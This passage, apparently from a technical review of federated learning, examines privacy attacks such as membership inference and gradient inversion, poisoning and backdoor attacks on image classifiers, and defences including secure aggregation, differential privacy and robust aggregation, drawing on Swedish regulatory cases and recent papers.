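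ε = ρ + 2 · √( ρ · ln(1/δ) )

Their values of ρ ran from 0.2 to 2. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these correspond to values of ε from about 4.5 to 15.6. The factor e^ε is about 90 at the lower end and in the millions at the upper end, where the proof places almost no limit on membership inference. Actual leakage may be much lower, as Andrew and colleagues' audit suggested for an attacker who sees only the final model.

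Only two of these models also used secure aggregation. For the rest, the server could read the updates it received, and users had to trust Google to add the noise and discard the raw updates.

### Secure hardware in place of a trusted server

Google has since moved Gboard's training into trusted execution environments on its own servers, to which phones upload encrypted data. *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning*, a Swedish government inquiry's report (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, 2026), explains how such hardware lets parties work together without fully trusting each other. They can check a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, that the environment is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. The data is readable inside the environment, so the calculations avoid the slowdown of homomorphic encryption.

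In this design, phones send training data instead of computing updates, so a dishonest owner can supply false data but not an arbitrary update. The operator can't read the data as long as the hardware is secure. If that security fails, the operator gets the data directly, without having to reconstruct it from updates.

The inquiry also points out that isolation does not protect against harmful code inside the environment. An attestation can identify the running program, but someone still has to read the program to check, for example, that it adds the promised noise. Secure hardware also does not replace differential privacy, because the finished model goes out to every phone.

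Secure hardware may have legal advantages too. In slides from April 2026, Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY (2026), said that processing data in a trusted execution environment can be safer than using ordinary cloud services, and that a company providing such an environment need not count as a data processor, which is someone who handles personal data on another's behalf.

### Federations with few members

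Groups of hospitals or data centres are much smaller than groups of phones. Zhao and colleagues say they usually have five to ten members, with more computing power and more trust between them. Such a group can rely on contracts and check the keys and the server's sums itself, but it is too small for summing or added noise to hide a single member well.

The inquiry describes several small groups that tried different defences. In one, a German and an Italian hospital used secure multiparty computation to compare treatments for patients with adrenal metastases. They encrypted their data and divided the work among three servers, each handling only part of the information. The hospitals received only statistics and averages. Either one could subtract its own figures to get the other's average, but an average over many patients reveals little about any one of them. The hospitals needed expert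 help to install and run the method, and the ethics approvals and contracts took a lot of work because it was new.

In Norway, banks explored training a joint model to detect money laundering. The banks would take turns training it, and after each turn someone would check the model for leaked data. These checks matter more here than in federated averaging, because each bank receives the model as the previous bank left it, not averaged with other banks' updates. Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, concluded in 2022 that the risk that someone could recreate personal data from the models was low, but hard to judge because the technique was new.

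In one pilot of HARPOCRATES, an EU research project that ended in September 2025, regional authorities trained local models to detect cyberattacks and combined them into a shared one. Homomorphic encryption protected the model information in transit, and the calculations ran in a trusted execution environment. Speed and memory use were good, but encryption lengthened the training. Each authority also needed enough data, similar in format and quality to the others' data.

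Such systems are still rare in public administration. In autumn 2025, the inquiry asked 38 Swedish public bodies which techniques they used, and 23 answered. Two used federated learning, two differential privacy, one secure multiparty computation and none homomorphic encryption. Nine reported using trusted execution environments, but the questionnaire called them "secure" environments, so some respondents may have meant something less strict. Some defence and police authorities declined to answer, so actual use may be higher. The main obstacles respondents reported were the complexity of the techniques and their lack of knowledge about them. Some were also unsure whether they were allowed to use the techniques.

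### The Swedish heart-failure project

In 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, chose the project for its first regulatory sandbox, in which it advises on how the law applies to a particular case. IMY published its conclusions in March 2023 as *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare*.

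Each provider would train a model on its own records, which included sex, age and length of stay. It would send the model's weights to a central server, receive the combined weights and train again. The providers tested this without real patient data.

IMY and the providers agreed on three legal questions:

| Question | IMY's answer |
|---|---|
| May each provider train on its own patients' data? | Apparently yes, as part of improving the quality of care |
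| Does the joint training disclose personal data to the other provider? | It may, because the weights can "remember" the data |
| Would such a disclosure be lawful? | Left open: patient data is generally secret, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied |

The second answer caused the difficulty, because the providers had chosen federated learning to avoid sharing patient data. IMY's *English Summary* says it is "possible, albeit cumbersome" for one provider to obtain the other's data, but that the same conclusion need not apply to other forms of federated learning.

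The attacker IMY considers is the other healthcare provider, which has the trained model and its own training records. The providers estimated that it would also need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY describes two attacks, the first of which is membership inference. The attacker runs its own training records and some invented ones through the shared model and notes the predicted risks. It then trains a second model, called a shadow model, to tell from these predictions which records were in the training data, and tries it on other plausible records. Any that seem to have been in the training data, and are not its own, probably came from the other provider, and a match would reveal that the person has heart failure.

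The attack might work less well than this suggests. Invented records can differ from real ones, so the shadow model might learn to recognise unrealistic patients instead of training data. To avoid this, a careful attacker would use records of real patients it had left out of training. IMY notes that the attack also requires the two providers' patients to be fairly similar.

In the second attack, which IMY calls model inversion, the attacker starts with a random record and changes its values until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY says the resulting record was probably in the training data, but this doesn't follow, because the model is supposed to give a high risk to anyone who is very ill, including people neither provider has ever treated.

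IMY reports no test of either attack. It relied on the providers' own account of the risk and concluded that it could not rule out disclosure, which requires much less evidence than showing that an attack works. Datatilsynet had judged how likely a leak was, which partly explains why the two authorities describe similar techniques so differently.

IMY does not discuss a stronger reason for concern. With only two members and a plain average, each provider can subtract its own contribution to recover the other's weights in every round, even under secure aggregation. It could then study the other's updates separately instead of only the finished model.

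### Why the project ended

Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended as a result of IMY's finding, despite its potential to improve care. They give the only account of how it ended. One of them works at AI Sweden, which supported the project, and most of the others work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. They may therefore know the case well but also have an interest in how people judge the technique. IMY did not forbid the project, but it left the third legal question open, and the providers would have had to find a legal basis for a disclosure they had hoped to avoid.

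Valadi and colleagues also write that IMY was worried about gradient inversion, but the attacks in IMY's report start from the shared model. IMY was concerned about an attack by the other client on patient records in tables. Valadi and colleagues' finding that a curious server can rarely reconstruct images from modern networks therefore does not address IMY's concern.

The inquiry noted in 2026 that the project had not tested any other privacy technique alongside federated learning, and that doing so might have changed the outcome. IMY had suggested measures including a simpler model, training the model less to avoid overfitting, and differential privacy, but had not examined them.

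A later article, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, examined IMY's concerns through experiments with standard textbook models. It compared differential privacy with fully homomorphic encryption and found the encryption promising. But encryption would not stop the membership attack that IMY describes, which uses only the combined model's outputs.

Differential privacy for individual patients' records addresses membership inference more directly, because the protection carries over to the shared model. Limiting training also makes sense, since the attack works best when a model fits its training records much better than new ones, but there is no proven bound on how much can still leak.

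### How far the official position has shifted

Valadi and colleagues write that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the risks properly. Their source is the government inquiry, not IMY, whose own position has changed less. In *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025), IMY urged the government to fund research on privacy-enhancing technology and called for clear guidance, because uncertainty about the rules discourages innovation. It noted that analysing data where it is has the advantage that nobody has to share the data or collect it in one place. But it warned that no technique gives complete protection, and it cited the heart-failure case without revising the conclusion. The slides from April 2026 recommend privacy-enhancing technologies in general.

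The inquiry also proposed that Sweden's agency for digital government, Digg, advise public bodies on these techniques, and that the Tax Agency run shared services for them, starting with secure multiparty computation. It recommended a government assignment to explore differential privacy in healthcare.

According to the inquiry's report, Swedish secrecy rules don't count encrypted information as disclosed if the recipient can't read it. This favours masking and encryption for the updates that hospitals send to a server. It doesn't settle whether the finished model discloses anything, because the hospitals can read the model. The inquiry accepts that it is hard to rule out that a model retains personal data, and concludes that federated learning needs to be combined with other privacy techniques.

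According to the inquiry, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says that anyone who claims an AI model is anonymous must be able to show that nobody can extract personal data from it. The board recommends considering tests of how well the model resists attempts to extract data, but there are no general guidelines for these tests. The inquiry warns that organisations may respond by protecting data more than necessary, which makes it less useful, or by not sharing it at all.

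The inquiry describes one method, the motivated-intruder test, which the UK's data-protection authority explains in its guidance. A reasonably competent person without specialist knowledge tries to identify people in supposedly anonymous data, using public sources such as the internet and libraries. If the attempts fail, the protection counts as sufficient. This would be a poor test of the heart-failure model, because the providers thought an attack would take specialist knowledge and an insider's own patient records. A model could pass and still be open to the attack that worried IMY. For a federation of hospitals, the tester should be an expert with everything a member hospital would have, including the shared model from every round.

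### Outside tests and attacks on live systems

The UK and US governments ran prize challenges for privacy-enhancing technologies in 2022 and 2023, and had outside red teams attack the finalists' federated learning entries as part of the judging. The entries were prototypes that ran on synthetic data, so the attacks could expose flaws in a design but not in how an operator runs a live service.

There seems to be no public account of a server operator or a client extracting other people's data from a live federated system. That is weak evidence about how often it happens, because such extraction can be hard to detect. In the Swedish design, a dishonest provider would already have the shared model and its own patients' records, so it could carry out the whole membership attack on its own computer after training had ended, without sending the server or the other provider any unusual messages.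 A curious server that kept copies of the updates would be just as hard to detect.

Active attacks can leave evidence in the altered weights that clients receive or the poisoned updates that the server receives, but this evidence is lost unless someone saves it. Operators could learn more about such attacks by keeping records, but a server that stored every readable update would also be storing what an attacker would need for gradient inversion later.

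## Combining defences: which pairs help and which conflict

No single defence covers all seven exposed points, so operators have to combine several. Robust aggregation conflicts with secure aggregation because robust rules compare the individual updates that masking and encryption hide. The two main workarounds are to have clients prove that their hidden updates respect a limit, or to have several servers jointly run the robust rule on updates that none of them can read.

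### Proving that a hidden update is short

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, added such proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. Each client sends a commitment to every entry of its update, which fixes the entry without revealing it. A Pedersen commitment to an entry w is gʷ · hʳ, where g and h are public and r is random. Multiplying commitments adds up the entries inside them. Here is a toy version with g = 2 and h = 3, in which all arithmetic wraps around at 23:

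| Client | Entry w | Random r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The product of the commitments is 12. The random numbers serve as masks, and secure aggregation reveals only their total, 18, to the server. Since 3¹⁸ is 2 modulo 23, the server divides 12 by 2 and gets 6. It then finds that 2⁹ is also 6 modulo 23, so the sum is 9.

A dishonest client could distort the sum by using one mask in its message and giving the other clients shares of a different one. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), each client therefore also sends gʳ, and the server checks that these values match the total of the masks.

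The client then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing anything else. For example, a client can show that an entry lies between 0 and 15 by proving that the entry has at most four binary digits. RoFL uses a type of proof called Bulletproofs. Their size grows logarithmically with the number of entries, but their computing time grows linearly. The server can limit either the size of each entry or the norm (overall magnitude) of the whole update, and it discards any update whose proof fails.

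A fixed limit on update length becomes too loose as honest updates shrink during training. Lycklama and colleagues instead have clients report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients don't have to prove their reports are true, because a lying minority can't move the median far.

RoFL keeps updates private even from a malicious server, but the checks on clients work only if the server follows the protocol.

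### Backdoors that pass the length check

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on the length of client updates, using handwritten digits from 3,383 clients and CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 clients. As in Sun and colleagues' tests of clipping, a suitable limit stopped an attacker with one client in every round from making the model misread ordinary 7s. When attackers made up 26.7% of the clients in each round of the digits test, that backdoor worked more than half the time despite the limit.

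Rare inputs were much easier to attack. One backdoor made the model read 7s written in the European style as 1s, and another made it mistake Southwest Airlines planes for trucks. With one malicious client in every round, the first backdoor reached 50% accuracy after 75 rounds and the second after 500. Honest clients rarely have such images, so their updates do little to undo the change. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them rare enough for the attack to work on them too. These attacks use only short updates, so a length proof can't detect them.

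Lycklama and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely with phones, because the attacker would have to control more than 1% of all devices to take part often enough. But in a federation of hospitals, every member may take part in every round.

The proofs also take a lot of computation. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, measured 278 seconds and 0.8 GB of communication for RoFL with 62,000 parameters, and 79 minutes and 11.4 GB with 818,000. *EIFFeL* (2021) describes a more general single-server system that can enforce arbitrary integrity checks on hidden updates. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as without poisoning, taking 2.4 seconds per round. ACORN, another single-server system, also enforces limits, and Kasyap and colleagues list it as secure against a malicious server. They object that such systems compare an update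 with a fixed bound or the previous model instead of with the other updates in the round.

### Running a robust rule on several servers

Several servers can compare updates without reading them. In the earlier example of splitting updates between two servers, clients 1 and 2 held 4 and 7. Server A received 31 and 58, and server B received 73 and 49. Each server subtracts client 1's share from client 2's. The results, 27 and −24, add up to the true difference of 3. The servers can subtract without communicating, but they have to communicate to multiply two hidden numbers. Comparing two hidden numbers needs even more communication, because the servers usually have to process them bit by bit. SafeFL is a framework for running robust rules this way on two or more servers. According to Kasyap and colleagues, a malicious server can't corrupt the computation if at least one other is honest.

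*FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) uses a filter that is easy to compute on shares. For every pair of clients, two servers count the bits in which the updates differ, then add up each client's counts. They exclude clients whose total is more than two standard deviations from the average, without learning which clients these are. Both servers then add noise to the sum of the remaining updates. The servers must follow the protocol and not collude with each other, though one may collude with clients.

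This filter can't reliably stop a large group of attackers, because the attackers also increase the standard deviation. Suppose eight honest clients each have a total of 100 and two attackers each have 200. The average is 120 and the standard deviation is 40, so the upper limit is exactly 200 and both attackers pass. In general, a fifth or more of the clients can never all be more than two standard deviations above the average. When Chandran and colleagues tested the filter with 20% of clients mislabelling their digits, accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 77.2% for a plain average.

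Chandran and colleagues also do not establish their claimed privacy level, ε, for ordinary updates. They set the noise according to the spread of the bit counts, which measures a client's influence correctly only if each entry is a single bit. Changing one bit of a 32-bit number can change its value by about two billion.

Kasyap and colleagues' system, PRoVeFL, runs Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust on encrypted updates. Each server handles part of the parameters, and all of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. Before any comparison, every update is multiplied by the same secret number r, which preserves the order of the values. If r is 10 and three clients hold 4, 7 and 9, the servers see differences of 30 and 20 instead of 3 and 2. The servers also check one another's results against the clients' commitments, and an honest server refuses to decrypt if a check fails. The design is meant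 to keep updates private and results correct as long as one server is honest, although any server can halt training.

In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of clients were malicious. With two servers and 100,000 parameters, communication rose from 0.06 GB for 10 clients to 5.9 GB for 200 with the trimmed mean, and from 0.11 GB to 26 GB with Krum.

PRoVeFL's privacy claim seems too strong, however. Its commitments have the form gᵘ with no random part, and g is public. A 16-bit entry u has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone can compute gᵘ for all of them and find the match. The differences also reveal relative positions, so from 30 and 20 a server learns that the middle value lies three fifths of the way between the other two. If the server colludes with two of the clients, it can work out r and the third value. Kasyap and colleagues add small random numbers to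 hide r, but these must stay too small to change the order of the values, so they conceal little.

| System | Servers | Check on hidden updates | Assumption about servers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 1 | Size limit | Must follow the protocol for the check to work | 278 s with 62,000 parameters |
| EIFFeL | 1 | Arbitrary integrity checks | Curious | 2.4 s per round with 100 clients |
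| ELSA | 2 | Size limit | One may be malicious | 3.8 s per server with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters |
| FLiPD | 2 | Filter on bit differences | Curious, no collusion between them | 7 GB between servers with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters |
| PRoVeFL | 2 or more | Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust and others | At least one honest | 1.5 s per server in the same test as ELSA, with a size limit only |

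### Masks and noise fit together

Secure aggregation and distributed noise work well together because both need only sums. Each client's share of the noise, 0.31 in the earlier example with 1,000 clients, would hardly protect an update on its own, but the masks ensure that the server never sees individual updates.

Adding a length proof to this pair is harder. Clipping limits an honest update to a length of at most 1, but each client's share of the noise, over a million entries, has a length of about 0.31 × √1,000,000 = 310. If clients prove the length of the noisy update, the limit must be at least that high, and an attacker can use all of it to push in one direction. One attacker could then move the average of 1,000 clients by 0.31, and four could outweigh all the honest clients. With 5,000 clients, each share falls to 0.14 per entry, and one attacker can move the average by only 0.027.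 The servers could also add the noise after the check, as in FLiPD, if the clients trust at least one server to do so.

### The price of privacy and robustness together

Adding noise to individual updates makes false ones harder to spot. If four honest clients send values near 1 and an attacker sends 3, the attacker stands out. If the honest clients add noise with a standard deviation of 1, they may send values such as −0.4 and 2.6, so 3 no longer stands out. Krum also keeps all the noise in the single update it selects, whereas averaging reduces it. If 1,000 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 9.7, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.31, compared with about 9.7 in the update Krum selects.

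Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved how much accuracy this must cost if the server is curious and each client protects its own records. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is at least

d / (ε² · n · m²) + (f / n) · 1 / (ε² · m²) + (f / n) · G²

Here n is the number of clients, f the number of malicious ones, m the number of records per client, d the number of parameters, and G how much the honest clients' data differ. The first term is the error from privacy alone, the last is the error from robustness alone, and the middle term arises only when a system needs both. Averaging over many clients removes most of the privacy noise if there are no attackers. If there are, the server can't distinguish a false update from an honest one distorted by noise, so part of the error remains however many clients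 take part.

The middle term is smaller than the first whenever the model has more parameters (d) than there are attackers (f), which is almost always true. However, this requires a good enough aggregation rule. For the medians, the known guarantee has an extra factor of d in the middle term, which makes it f times the first. With ten attackers, privacy could then add eleven times as much error as it would with no attackers.

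Allouah and colleagues matched the lower limit, up to a logarithmic factor, with a rule called SMEA. For n clients, f of them attackers, SMEA checks every possible group of n − f updates and averages the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. The number of groups grows from ten with ten clients and one attacker to about 17 trillion with 100 clients and ten attackers.

The lower limit applies only when the server is curious and privacy is very strong, with ε below about 0.018 for ten clients with 10,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness help each other when the server is trusted, because it can filter the raw updates before adding noise.

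### A client that poisons in order to spy

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a client that poisons the model to learn about other clients' data. The attacker takes the difference between successive shared models to get the average gradient, then searches for images that would have produced it. A pretrained network generates plausible candidates, and the attacker tries imitations of several aggregation rules because it doesn't know which one the server uses. The attacker also sends false updates to slow training, since less trained models tend to leak more.

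The tests used ten clients, batches of 100 images and five local steps. Reversing the sign of its update gave the attacker a lower reconstruction error than just listening, and cut the model's accuracy on digits from 81% to 48%. Standard defences sometimes made the leak worse:

- Robust rules lowered the attacker's error when it only listened or planted a backdoor. A rule that discards updates leaves fewer clients mixed together in the result.
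- Stronger local noise lowered the error during the first 20 rounds, probably because it also slowed training.
- Krum combined with local noise leaked more than no defence against both kinds of poisoning tested.

Other combinations helped. For example, the median made reconstruction harder when the attacker reversed its update on clothing images. Yue and colleagues note that encryption and secure aggregation don't stop this attack, which needs only the shared model.

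It is unclear how much private information these reconstructions contain. In one set of tests, the root-mean-square error after ten rounds was 0.25 to 0.29 for digits and 0.32 to 0.39 for clothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey rectangle of average brightness would have an error of about 0.31 for digits and 0.35 for clothing. The attack therefore did only slightly better than a guess that uses no client data, and sometimes worse. The search could also reduce the error slightly by finding a more typical image, without learning more about a client. The warning about Krum is the most convincing, because Krum passes on a single client's update.

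### Encrypting only the sensitive parameters

*SelectiveShield* (Li, Yan and Liu, 2025) combines encryption with noise by applying them to different parameters. Each client squares the entries of its gradient to estimate how sensitive each parameter is, and marks those that score above a threshold. Clients encrypt the parameters that enough clients have marked. Each client keeps its other marked parameters to itself and adds noise to the rest. One server adds up the updates, and a second, trusted server holds the decryption key.

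With 20 clients and ε = 1, the best versions reached 58.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.6% on CIFAR-100. The best of four other methods reached 57.1% and 32.9%. Some of the gain probably comes from letting each client keep parameters that suit its own data.

Li and colleagues also removed the noise to test how much the other two parts protect. An attack that infers which labels are present was 40% accurate when clients encrypted 29% of the parameters and kept 13% to themselves, and 90% accurate when they encrypted 2.3% and kept 1%. At a threshold of 0.2, which gave the best result on CIFAR-10, clients in this test encrypted less than 0.5% of the parameters, so privacy at that setting depends mostly on the noise.

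However, the sum of the encrypted parameters enters the finished model without noise, so the stated ε does not cover what other clients can learn from that model. Clients also exchange their lists of marked parameters, which reveal where each client's gradient is largest. The design assumes honest clients and has no defence against poisoning.

### A design for millions of phones

For phones, the best combination is secure aggregation, distributed noise and length proofs. Suppose each round includes 5,000 phones, all counted equally. The app fixes the model's architecture, and each phone mixes a hash of the model weights it received into its masks, as in Flamingo. A robust rule such as the median would add little here, since clipping alone was enough in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests with realistic shares of attackers.

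| Exposed point | What covers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Server chooses models and clients | Hash of the weights, fixed architecture | Tampered weights sent to everyone, rounds full of fake phones |
| Server sees each update | Masks | Collusion above the protocol's threshold |
| Server sees aggregate | Noise shares | Weak guarantee if ε is large |
| Client sees aggregate | Noise shares, many contributors | Weak guarantee if ε is large |
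| Client chooses its data | Length proof | Backdoors on rare inputs |
| Client alters its update | Length proof | Pushes that fit within the allowance for noise |
| Client gains weight | Equal weights | Fake phones |

If 0.1% of phones are malicious, a round contains five of them on average. If they used the whole allowance for noise, they could move the average by about 0.14 in the single-round example, while the honest updates could move it by at most 1. The allowance has to be larger if the noise must cover many rounds.

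Fake phones are the most serious gap. An operator that fills a round with them can uncover a real phone's update despite the masks, leaving it protected only by that phone's small share of noise. To prevent this, someone other than the operator would have to verify who takes part. RoFL's computation is also far too slow for most apps. A newer protocol whose checks need less computation, such as Armadillo, would be a better starting point, but its privacy proof assumes a curious server that still follows the protocol.

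### A design for ten hospitals

A sum of only ten updates hides each hospital's contribution poorly, so in this design each hospital adds noise to its update to protect individual patients before sending it. The hospital then splits the noisy update into shares for two servers run by independent institutions, which compute a trimmed mean on the shares. A trimmed mean is better than Krum here because Krum would output one hospital's whole update.

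| Exposed point | What covers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Server chooses models and clients | Fixed membership, inspection of the weights, patient-level noise | Subtle tampering that exposes a hospital's overall profile |
| Server sees each update | Shares on two servers, patient-level noise | A hospital's overall profile if the servers collude |
| Server sees aggregate | Patient-level noise | Facts about the hospitals' patients as a group |
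| Client sees aggregate | Patient-level noise | Clues to other hospitals' profiles |
| Client chooses its data | Trimmed mean, contracts | Backdoors on rare cases |
| Client alters its update | Trimmed mean | Shifts within the honest range, which noise widens |
| Client gains weight | Equal weights | Several hospitals acting together |

Because each hospital adds noise to its update, an attacker sees only noisy updates even if the servers collude or a protocol leaks, as PRoVeFL's commitments do. Masking with a plain sum would let each hospital add less noise, but the servers could no longer remove extreme values.

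The size of the model largely determines whether this is practical. Suppose each hospital has 10,000 patients, clips each patient's gradient to a length of 1 and sends the average. For ε = 0.5 in one round, the noise in each entry is 9.7 / 10,000 = 0.00097. Over 100 rounds it must be ten times as large, or 0.0097. With a million parameters, the noise in one hospital's update has a length of 9.7. Averaging ten hospitals reduces it only to about 3.1, while the true average gradient has a length of at most 1. With 10,000 parameters, which may be enough for tabular patient records, the noise after averaging is about 0.31. The smaller model also makes false updates easier to spot.

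A member with unusual patients, such as the children's hospital in the earlier example, would still be at a disadvantage under the trimmed mean. Before adopting it, the hospitals should compare each member's accuracy under the trimmed mean and under a plain average, and decide whether protection against one dishonest member is worth any loss of accuracy.
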